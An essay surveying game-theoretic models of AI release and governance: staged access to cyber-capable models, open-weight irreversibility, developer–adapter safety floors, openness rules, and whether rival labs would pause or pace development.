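Anthropic widened access in stages. By early June the programme had grown to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 9 June, 63 days after the launch, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable 5, passes queries on risky topics such as cybersecurity to a weaker model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some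 of these safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

In August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model their own instructions, such as to write an exploit. On 6 October, 26 weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. The latest version is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

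A 24-week window would have closed on 22 September. Anthropic released the model's general abilities much sooner and has kept the dangerous ones restricted for longer. The developer that Landolt and colleagues describe can't do this, because it controls only the date when attackers get the whole model. They suggest adding safeguards in future work. How much Fable 5 helps attackers depends on how well its safeguards work, and Anthropic expects somebody to eventually find a general way around them.

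Glasswing also suggests that the model's assumptions about patching are too optimistic. This matters because the success rates for writing and testing patches affect the model's results more than any others. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But in its May update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds and knew of 629 patches.

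*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives reasons to treat such counts with care. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, found 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed records when its dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. Companies that fix their own code can move faster than volunteers. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But where people have to check and fix each flaw, a better model mostly adds to the backlog, and the main benefit of early access is that attackers have to wait for the model.

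Even that benefit depends on keeping attackers out. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. If attackers did get the model on the first day, the delay would hurt the developer without helping defenders. On Landolt and colleagues' figures, a 24-week window is still better than public release if the chance of such a leak is below about 65%. That is a generous margin, but each organisation added to the programme makes a leak more likely.

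### When a second developer might release first

A head start also ends early if another developer gives attackers a comparable model. In Landolt and colleagues' model, if a rival did this in week 6 of a 24-week window, the remaining 18 weeks would reduce the first developer's payoff by 0.9 and protect nobody. This could realistically happen. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded some of the largest jumps in models' hacking ability it had ever seen. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes them to two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

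Competition can also make developers release sooner than they would like. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that when two firms each fear the other will adopt a new technology first, the threat can push adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not an estimate for any real developer. Suppose a model's quality after $t$ units of development is $1 - e^{-t}$, so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. Earnings are proportional to the quality at release, and the discount rate is 0.1. A developer with the whole market to itself earns

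$$F(t) = e^{-0.1t}\,(1 - e^{-t}),$$

which is highest when $e^{-t} = 1/11$, at about $t = 2.4$. The model's quality is then 0.91 and the developer earns 0.715.

Now suppose the developer has an equally capable rival, and whoever releases first keeps 70% of the market. Once one developer has released, the other has no reason to hurry, so it waits until $t = 2.4$ and earns 30% of 0.715, or 0.215. If both planned to release at $t = 2.4$ and share the market equally, each would earn 0.358. But either could earn 0.50 by releasing just before the other, and the other would then want to release even earlier. This undercutting stops when $0.7\,F(t) = 0.215$, at about $t = 0.38$. The first model to reach the market has a quality of only 0.32, and each developer earns 0.215.

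| First releaser's share of the market | Time of first release | Quality at first release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no rival) | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Even a 51% share brings the release forward considerably, because the first releaser's advantage is permanent in this illustration. Fudenberg and Tirole found that firms can both wait if the gain from going first is small enough. The same happens here if a rival can answer a release immediately and still get half the market, because neither developer then gains by releasing early. Both releasing at 2.4 is then an equilibrium.

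A developer could also bind itself not to release before 2.4. Its rival could then safely wait until just before that date and earn 0.50, while the bound developer would still earn 0.215, the same as in the race. Buyers would get a much better first model. However, the rival has to believe that the restriction is binding, or it would go back to releasing at 0.38. Each developer would also prefer that the other bind itself. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that with more than two competitors, the payoffs from leading and following need not be equal, so a developer that bound itself might earn less than it would in the race.

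Fear of a rival's carelessness can make the race worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer hurries to release first because it thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own. In the illustration, if each developer assigns a loss of 0.1 to its rival going first, the first release moves from 0.38 to 0.18, so concern for safety leads both to release an even less finished model.

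In 2026 the leading developers did not race to give the public their models' full hacking abilities. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its more capable models. In late June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This may be because most customers have no use for hacking tools, so developers can compete for them while blocking the most dangerous requests. Government pressure also makes it less attractive to release these abilities first. Neither customer demand nor government pressure protects defenders from a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

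### Why open weights cannot be taken back

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can monitor users, improve safeguards and shut the model down. If it instead releases open weights, which anyone can download, it permanently loses these powers. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and that releasing a model with dangerous abilities this way creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

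Publishing the weights is therefore a binding commitment that doesn't depend on trust in the developer. Followers can value this because a firm that builds on open weights knows the developer can't later change the model or switch it off. This holds whatever the developer's reasons for publishing, which may include undercutting rivals on price.

Hosted access offers no such assurance. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply, so the defenders lost access too. Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations* (2026) reports that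 the government let some of them use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The power to withdraw a model is most valuable when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 1 a month for two years, and a 10% chance of causing harm of 10 a month. A developer that hosts the model and withdraws it after one bad month can expect a net benefit of $0.9 \times 24 - 0.1 \times 10 = 20.6$. If it publishes the weights instead, the harm continues for the full two years, and the expected net benefit is $0.9 \times 24 - 0.1 \times 240 = -2.4$. Even after a withdrawal, though, attackers keep any exploits they have already built.

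Open-weight models also limit how long any developer can delay attackers. AISI found that the best open models it tested by mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October. The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues recommend is about five and a half months, so an open model could catch up at about the time the window ends, or sooner. AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not show how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview.

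Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from the progress of open models that debating whether to restrict access is now pointless. That goes too far if defenders can use the months they gain, since early access is only supposed to provide a few months. But the period after a fix appears is also dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users could install the update, for about $1,000 each. Landolt and colleagues' model excludes this case because it assumes attackers can't study a patch until it ships.

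A developer can quickly commit to openness by publishing a model's weights, but no single act commits it to restraint in the same way, because it can still release a withheld model later.

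## Developers, the firms that adapt their models, and regulators

Many AI products are made jointly by a developer and an adapter, such as a travel agency that turns a general-purpose model into a chatbot. Both can make the product safer, but each would rather the other paid for it, so a regulator must decide which to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a mild rule aimed only at adapters can make the product less safe than no rule.

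### The game without regulation

The researchers call their model a fine-tuning game, after the further training that fits an AI model to a particular task. The regulator moves first by announcing minimum safety levels, or floors, for the developer, the adapter or both. The firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer brings the AI model to a safety level $b_0$, and the adapter sees this and raises it to $b_1$. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

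In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. Write $s$ for the developer's share of the revenue, $r$ for the revenue from each unit of final safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ for the two firms' cost coefficients. The developer and the adapter earn

$$U_0 = s r b_1 - c_0 b_0^2, \qquad U_1 = (1-s) r b_1 - c_1 (b_1 - b_0)^2.$$

The adapter pays only for what it adds, and the squares mean that each further unit costs more than the last.

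We can solve the game backwards, starting with the adapter. Another unit of safety brings it $(1-s)r$ and costs it $2c_1(b_1 - b_0)$, so it stops at

$$b_1 = b_0 + \frac{(1-s)r}{2c_1}.$$

The adapter therefore adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, so it expects each unit it adds to raise final safety by one unit. It stops when the next unit would cost more than its share of the revenue from that unit, at $b_0 = sr/(2c_0)$.

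Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, $r$ is 4 and both cost coefficients are 1. The developer brings safety to 1 and the adapter raises it to 2. The revenue is 8, so each firm receives 4, pays 1 and earns 3.

### Why a weak floor backfires

Suppose the regulator requires the adapter to deliver a safety level of at least 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it already delivers. If the developer still invests 1, nothing changes. But if the developer invests nothing, the adapter has to reach 1.9 on its own. Revenue is then 7.6, and each firm collects half. The developer has no costs, so it keeps its full 3.8. The adapter pays $1.9^2 = 3.61$ and keeps 0.19, which is still better than walking away. The developer therefore invests nothing, and the floor lowers safety from 2 to 1.9.

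Without the floor, the developer has a reason to invest because any cut would reduce final safety and its own revenue. With the floor, the adapter must by law make up for any cut that would leave safety below the floor. A developer that invests nothing under a floor of 1.5 earns 3, the same as it earns without the floor, so it free-rides when the floor is above 1.5. Any floor between 1.5 and 2 therefore lowers safety to the level of the floor.

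Laufer and colleagues proved that some floors just below the unregulated level always have this effect, as long as both firms get some of the revenue. The range of these floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In this example, it starts at 1.75 if the developer gets a quarter of the revenue and at about 1.26 if the developer gets three quarters. The researchers also give an example with three adapters, in which a floor on the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe.

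Floors above 2 raise safety here, but they let the developer profit at the adapter's expense. The developer contributes just enough to keep the adapter from withdrawing. It does best under a floor of 4.5, when it invests 1.5 and earns 6.75 while the adapter earns nothing. A developer in this position would have good reason to support strict rules for the firms that build on its model but no rules for itself.

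### How floors for both firms can help both

The regulator can stop the developer from free riding by also setting a minimum investment for it, but that minimum must be high enough. If the developer must invest at least 0.5 and the adapter must bring safety to 1.9, the developer invests exactly 0.5 and earns $3.8 - 0.25 = 3.55$, and safety is still 1.9. If the developer's minimum is 0.9, investing just that amount would earn it 2.99, so it invests 1 instead and earns 3, and safety returns to 2.

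Higher floors can leave both firms better off than they were without regulation. The last row of this table shows the best example.

| Floors | Developer brings safety to | Adapter brings safety to | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Adapter 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 0 |
| Developer 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Developer 0.9, adapter 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
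| Developer 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. The floors of 2 and 4 correct this and maximize the firms' joint earnings.

The firms could not reach this outcome with a voluntary pledge. Once the developer had invested 2, the adapter would stop at 3, because it would earn 5 instead of 4. The developer would then earn only 2, less than it earns with no agreement, so it would not invest 2. A law that stops the adapter from cutting its work short makes the developer's investment worthwhile, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation of both firms as a commitment device. They suggest this may help explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation, since both would be willing to pay for such a law.

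They also proved that, whatever the split, both firms gain if the regulator sets the developer's floor slightly above the level it would choose without regulation, and raises the adapter's floor above its own unregulated level by twice as much. The researchers claim that regulating both firms achieves more than regulating one. This is right if the aim is to benefit everybody, but the table shows that a strict floor for the adapter alone can produce more safety.

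In a fuller version of the game, customers also pay for performance. Laufer and colleagues solved this version for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and found both effects again. When they let the costs of safety and performance affect each other and regulated only the adapter, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the adapter.

### What the results depend on

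The worked example keeps the revenue shares fixed, but firms may renegotiate once they know the rules. If they respond to the 1.9 floor by choosing a split that gives them equal earnings, the developer's share falls to about 26%, and each firm earns about 2. The developer still invests nothing and safety stays at 1.9, but the developer is now worse off too. If the firms instead choose the split that maximises their joint earnings, the developer takes 88% of the revenue and invests 0.95, and the adapter earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues found that regulation can backfire under four different theories of bargaining. Safety can therefore fall even when the shares aren't fixed, but the developer's windfall depends on fixed shares.

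The developer also needs to know the adapter's costs. Under the 1.9 floor, an adapter whose cost coefficient was just 6% higher than expected would leave the market if the developer had invested nothing. Such mistakes are plausible, since *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the builders of a base model may not know how others will fine-tune it, or for what purpose. By investing just 0.53, the developer could keep the adapter in the market even if the coefficient were twice as high as expected, while still earning about 3.52. Uncertainty therefore leads the developer to invest in some of the safety itself, but the final safety level is still 1.9.

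The good result depends more on enforcement than the bad one does. Under the floors of 2 and 4, the adapter gains 1 by breaking the law and stopping at 3. If the regulator inspects one adapter in five, the fine must exceed 5 to prevent this. The developer would gain even more, about 2.6, by cutting its investment to about 1.17 if it could count on the adapter to comply. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) argues that AI overseers should plan for limited inspection capacity as airport security does, by treating the choice of what to inspect as a leader's move in a Stackelberg game.

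The backfiring result also depends on how the adapter's safety work relates to the developer's. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that serves several competing adapters and finds no backfiring. In this model, adapters lose money from accidents and reduce the risk by gathering more training data at a constant cost per example. Each adapter stops when another example would cost more than it saves. That point depends on the total amount of safety training, so an adapter that is still investing makes up any shortfall the developer leaves, with or without a law. A legal floor below the level that adapters already reach therefore has no effect.

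Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The main reason seems to be how the adapter decides how much safety to add. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated adapter adds the same amount however little the developer has done, and only the regulatory minimum makes it add more. Regulators would therefore want to know how adapters respond when a base model gets less safe. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and covers only everyday errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice. An adapter may be unable to make up for a developer's neglect of catastrophic risks.

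In both models, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone never lowers safety as long as the firms stay in the market. In Tsoy's model, the developer tends to invest less in safety than would be best for the industry, because its safety work benefits every firm that adapts its model and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

### Openness as the developer's first move

Developers also move first when they decide how easy their models will be to adapt. Publishing documentation, tools or the weights themselves helps the firms that adapt the model and so increases its use, but it can also help those firms switch to a rival later. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, and this account follows their November 2026 revision.

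The game has two periods. In the first, the developer chooses its openness $\eta$ and charges a high or low fee per unit of use. The adapter then decides how much to invest in its product, which determines the product's usage, $Q_1$. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the adapter stays with the developer or switches.

Two things make the adapter's later work cheaper. Its experience with the developer's model divides the cost of continuing with that model by $1 + kQ_1$, where $k$ measures how much it learns from use. The material that the developer has published divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by $1 + \eta$. In the second period both developers are fully open and charge the low fee, so the adapter stays if

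$$kQ_1 \ge \eta.$$

More openness increases $Q_1$, which builds loyalty, but it also raises the threshold that loyalty has to exceed. A lower fee increases $Q_1$ without raising that threshold.

Xu and colleagues find that the developer chooses among three strategies, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table uses the values from one of their examples, in which the adapter takes in 5 per unit of use before paying the fee, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and full openness is set at 1.5.

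| Learning, $k$ | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Adapter stays? | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | No | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Yes | 7.92 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Yes | 9.49 |

When the adapter learns little, keeping it would require too much secrecy, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the adapter leave. Once the learning parameter $k$ passes about 0.19, the developer restricts openness to keep the adapter. Above about 0.24, it cuts its fee instead. The adapter then uses the model more and gains so much experience with it that the developer can keep it while being nearly fully open. Openness therefore falls and then rises as $k$ increases.

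Real developers have moved both towards and away from openness. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, introduced in 2026, while OpenAI added open-weight models to its closed ones. They warn that such choices don't show which strategy a firm is following, because differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern. In their model, the adapter maximises its profit in the current period and ignores the risk of becoming dependent on one developer.

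### When openness rules change the choice

If a law requires full openness, a developer that was following Harvest already complies. One that was following Defend opens its model and keeps its high fee, which increases use in both periods. But the law can do harm if the developer was following Dominate. In the illustration with $k = 0.26$, such a developer cannot keep the adapter under full openness, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. It raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, although the model is now easier to adapt. Second-period use rises only from 13.55 to 14.06. The total benefit to firms and users falls by about 3%.

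Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In their illustration, the law does harm only when $k$ is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they analyse. It does good over a wider range, from about 0.19 to 0.257. The trap can disappear if adapters can take some of their experience to a rival. Their measure of welfare also leaves out the safety benefits and compliance costs of disclosure. The result is therefore a weak argument against openness rules, but a good reason to check how developers would change their prices.

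Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. If the government pays adapters a small amount for each unit of use, a developer that was charging the low fee may switch to the high one and make its model less open. The adapter then pays more than before, even after subtracting the subsidy.

Legislators more often reward openness than require it. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents such a rule as a threshold on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, with a penalty for models below the threshold. The developer can meet the threshold, keep its model closed and pay the penalty, or withdraw from the market.

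Its choice depends on how good the model already is. Write $a_0$ for the model's performance when the developer releases it, $a_1$ for its performance after adaptation, and $\omega$ for its openness. With half the revenue from a closed model going to the developer, and small values for its other gains and costs, the developer's payoff before any penalty is

$$(0.1\,\omega + 0.5(1-\omega))\,a_1 - a_0\,\omega - 0.01(1-\omega)\,a_1.$$

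The first term contains the developer's share of the revenue, which falls as openness increases, and a smaller gain in reputation, which rises. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the third is the cost of running it for others.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If $a_0$ is 0.1, the developer earns 0.049 by staying closed and 0.034 by meeting the threshold, so a penalty above 0.015 makes it comply. If $a_0$ is 1, it earns 0.49 by staying closed and loses 0.15 by complying, so it will pay any penalty up to 0.49 and withdraw if the penalty is higher.

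These figures are based on a fixed revenue split, whereas Qiu and colleagues let the firms negotiate the split once they know the rule. They find that when a model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both firms, because the adapter's improvements bring in more revenue and the developer gets a larger share of it. When a model is strong, the rule can at best shift earnings from the developer to the adapter, and a badly set rule costs both firms money without making the model any more open. They conclude that openness rules should change as models improve.

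### Whether the regulator can move first

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, propose treating all of AI governance as a Stackelberg game between firms and regulators. In their view, firms should lead in ordinary commercial uses, where mistakes such as a poor shopping recommendation do little harm and officials can't easily foresee where the technology is going. Regulators should lead in medicine, self-driving cars and military uses, and for any system above a set level of capability. They give no worked example, and they assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which a regulator can't count on.

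It also assumes that leadership can be assigned, but a regulator leads only if it settles its rules before firms invest. Zhang and colleagues themselves observe that policymakers struggle to keep up with the technology.

The fine-tuning game shows how much the order of moves can matter. Suppose a regulator cares only about safety and can regulate only the adapter. If the regulator moves first, it can set a floor of 8. The developer then has to invest 4 to keep the adapter in the market, and neither firm earns anything. If the regulator moves after the developer has invested, it can set the floor only as high as the adapter will accept given that investment. The developer anticipates this, invests 1.5, and earns 6.75. The regulator sets a floor of 4.5, which gives it a little over half the safety it would get by moving first.

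Regulators can sometimes lead without knowing what firms will build, by committing in advance to how they will treat any model that meets a certain criterion. For example, Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act uses computation thresholds to help decide which firms have duties under it. These thresholds can apply to models that don't exist yet.

A rule like this can go out of date. In the openness example, a threshold of 0.5 with a penalty of 0.1 makes the developer of the weak model open it. Once performance has risen from 0.1 to 1, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. Raising the penalty alone would eventually drive the developer out of the market. To get the model opened, the regulator would also have to lower the threshold. If it lowered the threshold to 0.2, for instance, a penalty of just over 0.25 would be enough. The regulator could write such adjustments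 into the law from the start, and Qiu and colleagues recommend penalties that vary with a model's performance. If it makes them only after seeing each new model, developers can choose their investments with the next revision in mind, which makes them the leaders again. Such revisions also come too late for any model whose weights are already public.

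## Whether one developer's restraint leads its rivals to slow down

When regulators move too late, developers could still hold back voluntarily. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic head Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask what two firms would do without such an agreement if each could see whether the other had stopped.

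### When a visible stop makes the rival stop

In their model, each firm's technology improves by one unit a year until the firm stops, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm keeps going, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got, and it disappears once both have stopped. If the firms stop at dates $t_1$ and $t_2$, firm 1's payoff is

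$$U_1 = \int_0^\infty e^{-rs - \Lambda_s}\, \pi\big(\min(s, t_1), \min(s, t_2)\big)\, ds,$$

where $\pi$ is its yearly profit, $r$ is the discount rate and $e^{-\Lambda_s}$ is the chance that no disaster has happened by date $s$.

Suppose, for example, that firm 1's yearly profit is $e^{0.5 t_1 - 0.25 t_2}$ and firm 2's is $e^{0.5 t_2 - 0.25 t_1}$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their technology levels. The discount rate is 0.1. The hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, is $0.2e^{0.4t}$ when the leading firm is at level $t$. The form of the profits comes from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and the numbers are only for illustration.

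Suppose firm 2 has already stopped. Firm 1 can raise its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year by continuing, so it continues until the hazard reaches 0.5, after 2.29 years. Now suppose both firms are still active at that date. If firm 1 stops, firm 2 will see this and stop too, because it now faces the choice firm 1 faced in the first case. If firm 1 continues, its best possible outcome is that firm 2 stops and firm 1 gains a lead, but even that is now worth less than stopping, because the hazard exceeds the gain. Firm 1 therefore stops, and so does firm 2.

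Both firms would be better off stopping much earlier. When they advance together, each firm's profits grow by only $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a year, and the hazard reaches 0.25 after 0.56 years.

| Firm 1 stops after | Firm 2 stops after | Chance of disaster | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 years | 0.56 years | 12% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.56 years | 2.29 years | 53% | 4.3 | 12.6 |
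| 2.29 years | 2.29 years | 53% | 8.7 | 8.7 |

If firm 1 stops at 0.56 years, firm 2's best response is to continue, which earns it 12.6 instead of the 10.1 it would get by stopping. A visible stop doesn't make stopping the rival's best response until 2.29 years. Because each firm can see whether the other has stopped, they don't race forever, but they still face a 53% chance of disaster before they stop.

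Fudenberg and Koh proved that, for a wide range of profit functions, neither firm continues past a threshold date. This is the first date at which a firm's proportional gain from continuing while its rival stands still is no larger than the hazard. In some cases one firm stops early and the other continues for a while, up to the threshold at most.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm that stops still bears the current hazard and only prevents it from rising further. Fudenberg and Koh show that a lone firm then compares its profit growth with $\lambda'/(r + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the hazard and $\lambda'$ is how fast it is rising. In the example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so a firm that can raise its profits by 0.5 a year never stops, however dangerous the technology becomes.

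### Slow news and distrust

A firm may not find out immediately that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with the same profits and discount rate but a constant hazard of 1 a year, high enough that both firms should stop immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, and racing for ever is worth 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out. If the rival finds out after two years on average and then stops, stopping first is worth 3.24.

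With hazard $\lambda$, and with $a$ and $b$ for the effects of a firm's own technology and its rival's on its profit, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than

$$\frac{\lambda - a + b}{r a},$$

which is 15 years here. Stopping together is still an equilibrium too, so slow news makes an endless race possible without making it certain. When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot, but with fast enough news the expected overshoot is short. It is hard to imagine a developer shutting down its research and nobody noticing for 15 years, so slow news alone is not much of an obstacle in this example.

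Distrust is more of a problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below 8.7%, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race for ever. Stopping is worthwhile if a rational rival is expected to stop at the same moment, but neither firm would stop first.
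- Above 17.4%, stopping first can pay, and endless races between two rational firms become rare. Their probability is at most 4.4% when each firm gives even odds that the other is rational.

These percentages are low because stopping together is worth much more than racing in this example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the always-racing zone would end at about 38% under the formulas, and the middle zone would vanish. Firms that agree a technology is dangerous can therefore need very different amounts of trust, depending on how dangerous they think it is.

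A modest improvement in monitoring could also make things worse, even if a larger one would make them better. Firms that put the chance that a rival is rational at about 8.3% may manage to stop together if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 years, they always race, because each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and so neither stops first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is shorter than 0.56 years.

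### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Real developers can pause and then resume. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down enough for safety research to catch up. Later that month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

Each firm now chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1 and determines the level of capability that is safe. A disaster can occur only when the leading firm is above that level, and the hazard may grow with the distance above it. A disaster again ends both firms' profits. Firm 1's profit is $e^{aA_1 - bA_2}$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two firms' capabilities and $a$ is larger than $b$.

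Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, firms that are tied advance at speed $g$ once they reach the safe level, so they run no risk. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. If both are far beyond the safe level, they race, because waiting for safety research would take too long.

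Start with two level firms exactly at the safe level. If both pace for ever, each one's profits grow at rate $g(a-b)$. If both race for ever, profits grow at $a - b$ but the firms face the hazard. The effective hazard, $h$, is the constant hazard that would make this race exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, possibly rising one. Per unit of current profit, the two outcomes are worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(a-b)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (a-b) + h}.$$

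Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$h \ge (1-g)(a-b).$$

The condition compares both firms pacing forever with both racing forever. It leaves out any gain from racing while the rival keeps pacing, because the rival would see this and respond. When the condition fails, no equilibrium of this kind keeps the firms pacing forever, since either can secure at least $R$ by racing, whatever the other does.

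Fudenberg and Koh use $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $r = 3$, $g = 0.5$ and an effective hazard of $h = 0.9$. This meets the condition that the hazard be at least 0.5, and each firm gets 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. But racing is also an equilibrium if $h$ is at most $(1-g)a$, which is 1 here. Above that level, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Between the two cutoffs, whether slowing down benefits the leader depends on what its rival does after catching up. Suppose one firm is ahead by only 0.1 and exactly at the safe level. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then slows down too, the leader gets 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start. The leader must therefore choose based on what it expects the rival to do, which it can't determine from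 the rival's current speed alone.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier by lowering both cutoffs. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium when $g$ is 0.5. If $g$ rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. However, the model takes $g$ as given, so it doesn't cover firms that cut their spending on safety research to go faster.

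### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version of their model in which a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lead of $(1-g)$ times the lag before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but does not close the gap.

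With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheats gets 0.345 if there is no lag, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 and 0.410 if the lag is 1. Honest pacing is worth 0.400, so pacing lasts only if the lag is at most about 0.61. Secrecy undermines pacing most when pacing is barely better than racing. At a hazard of 0.55, for example, this limit falls to about 0.04. If the effective hazard is at least $(1-g)a$, pacing lasts however long the lag is.

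A developer can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, work inside the company. The developer would still be free to race, but its rivals would find out sooner if it did.

### What a binding first move would add

The firms in these two models cannot bind themselves in advance. In the first model, a stop is permanent, but a firm can't promise beforehand to stop when its rival does. In the second, a firm can change its speed whenever it likes. All the restraint described so far comes from each firm's expectation of how the other will react.

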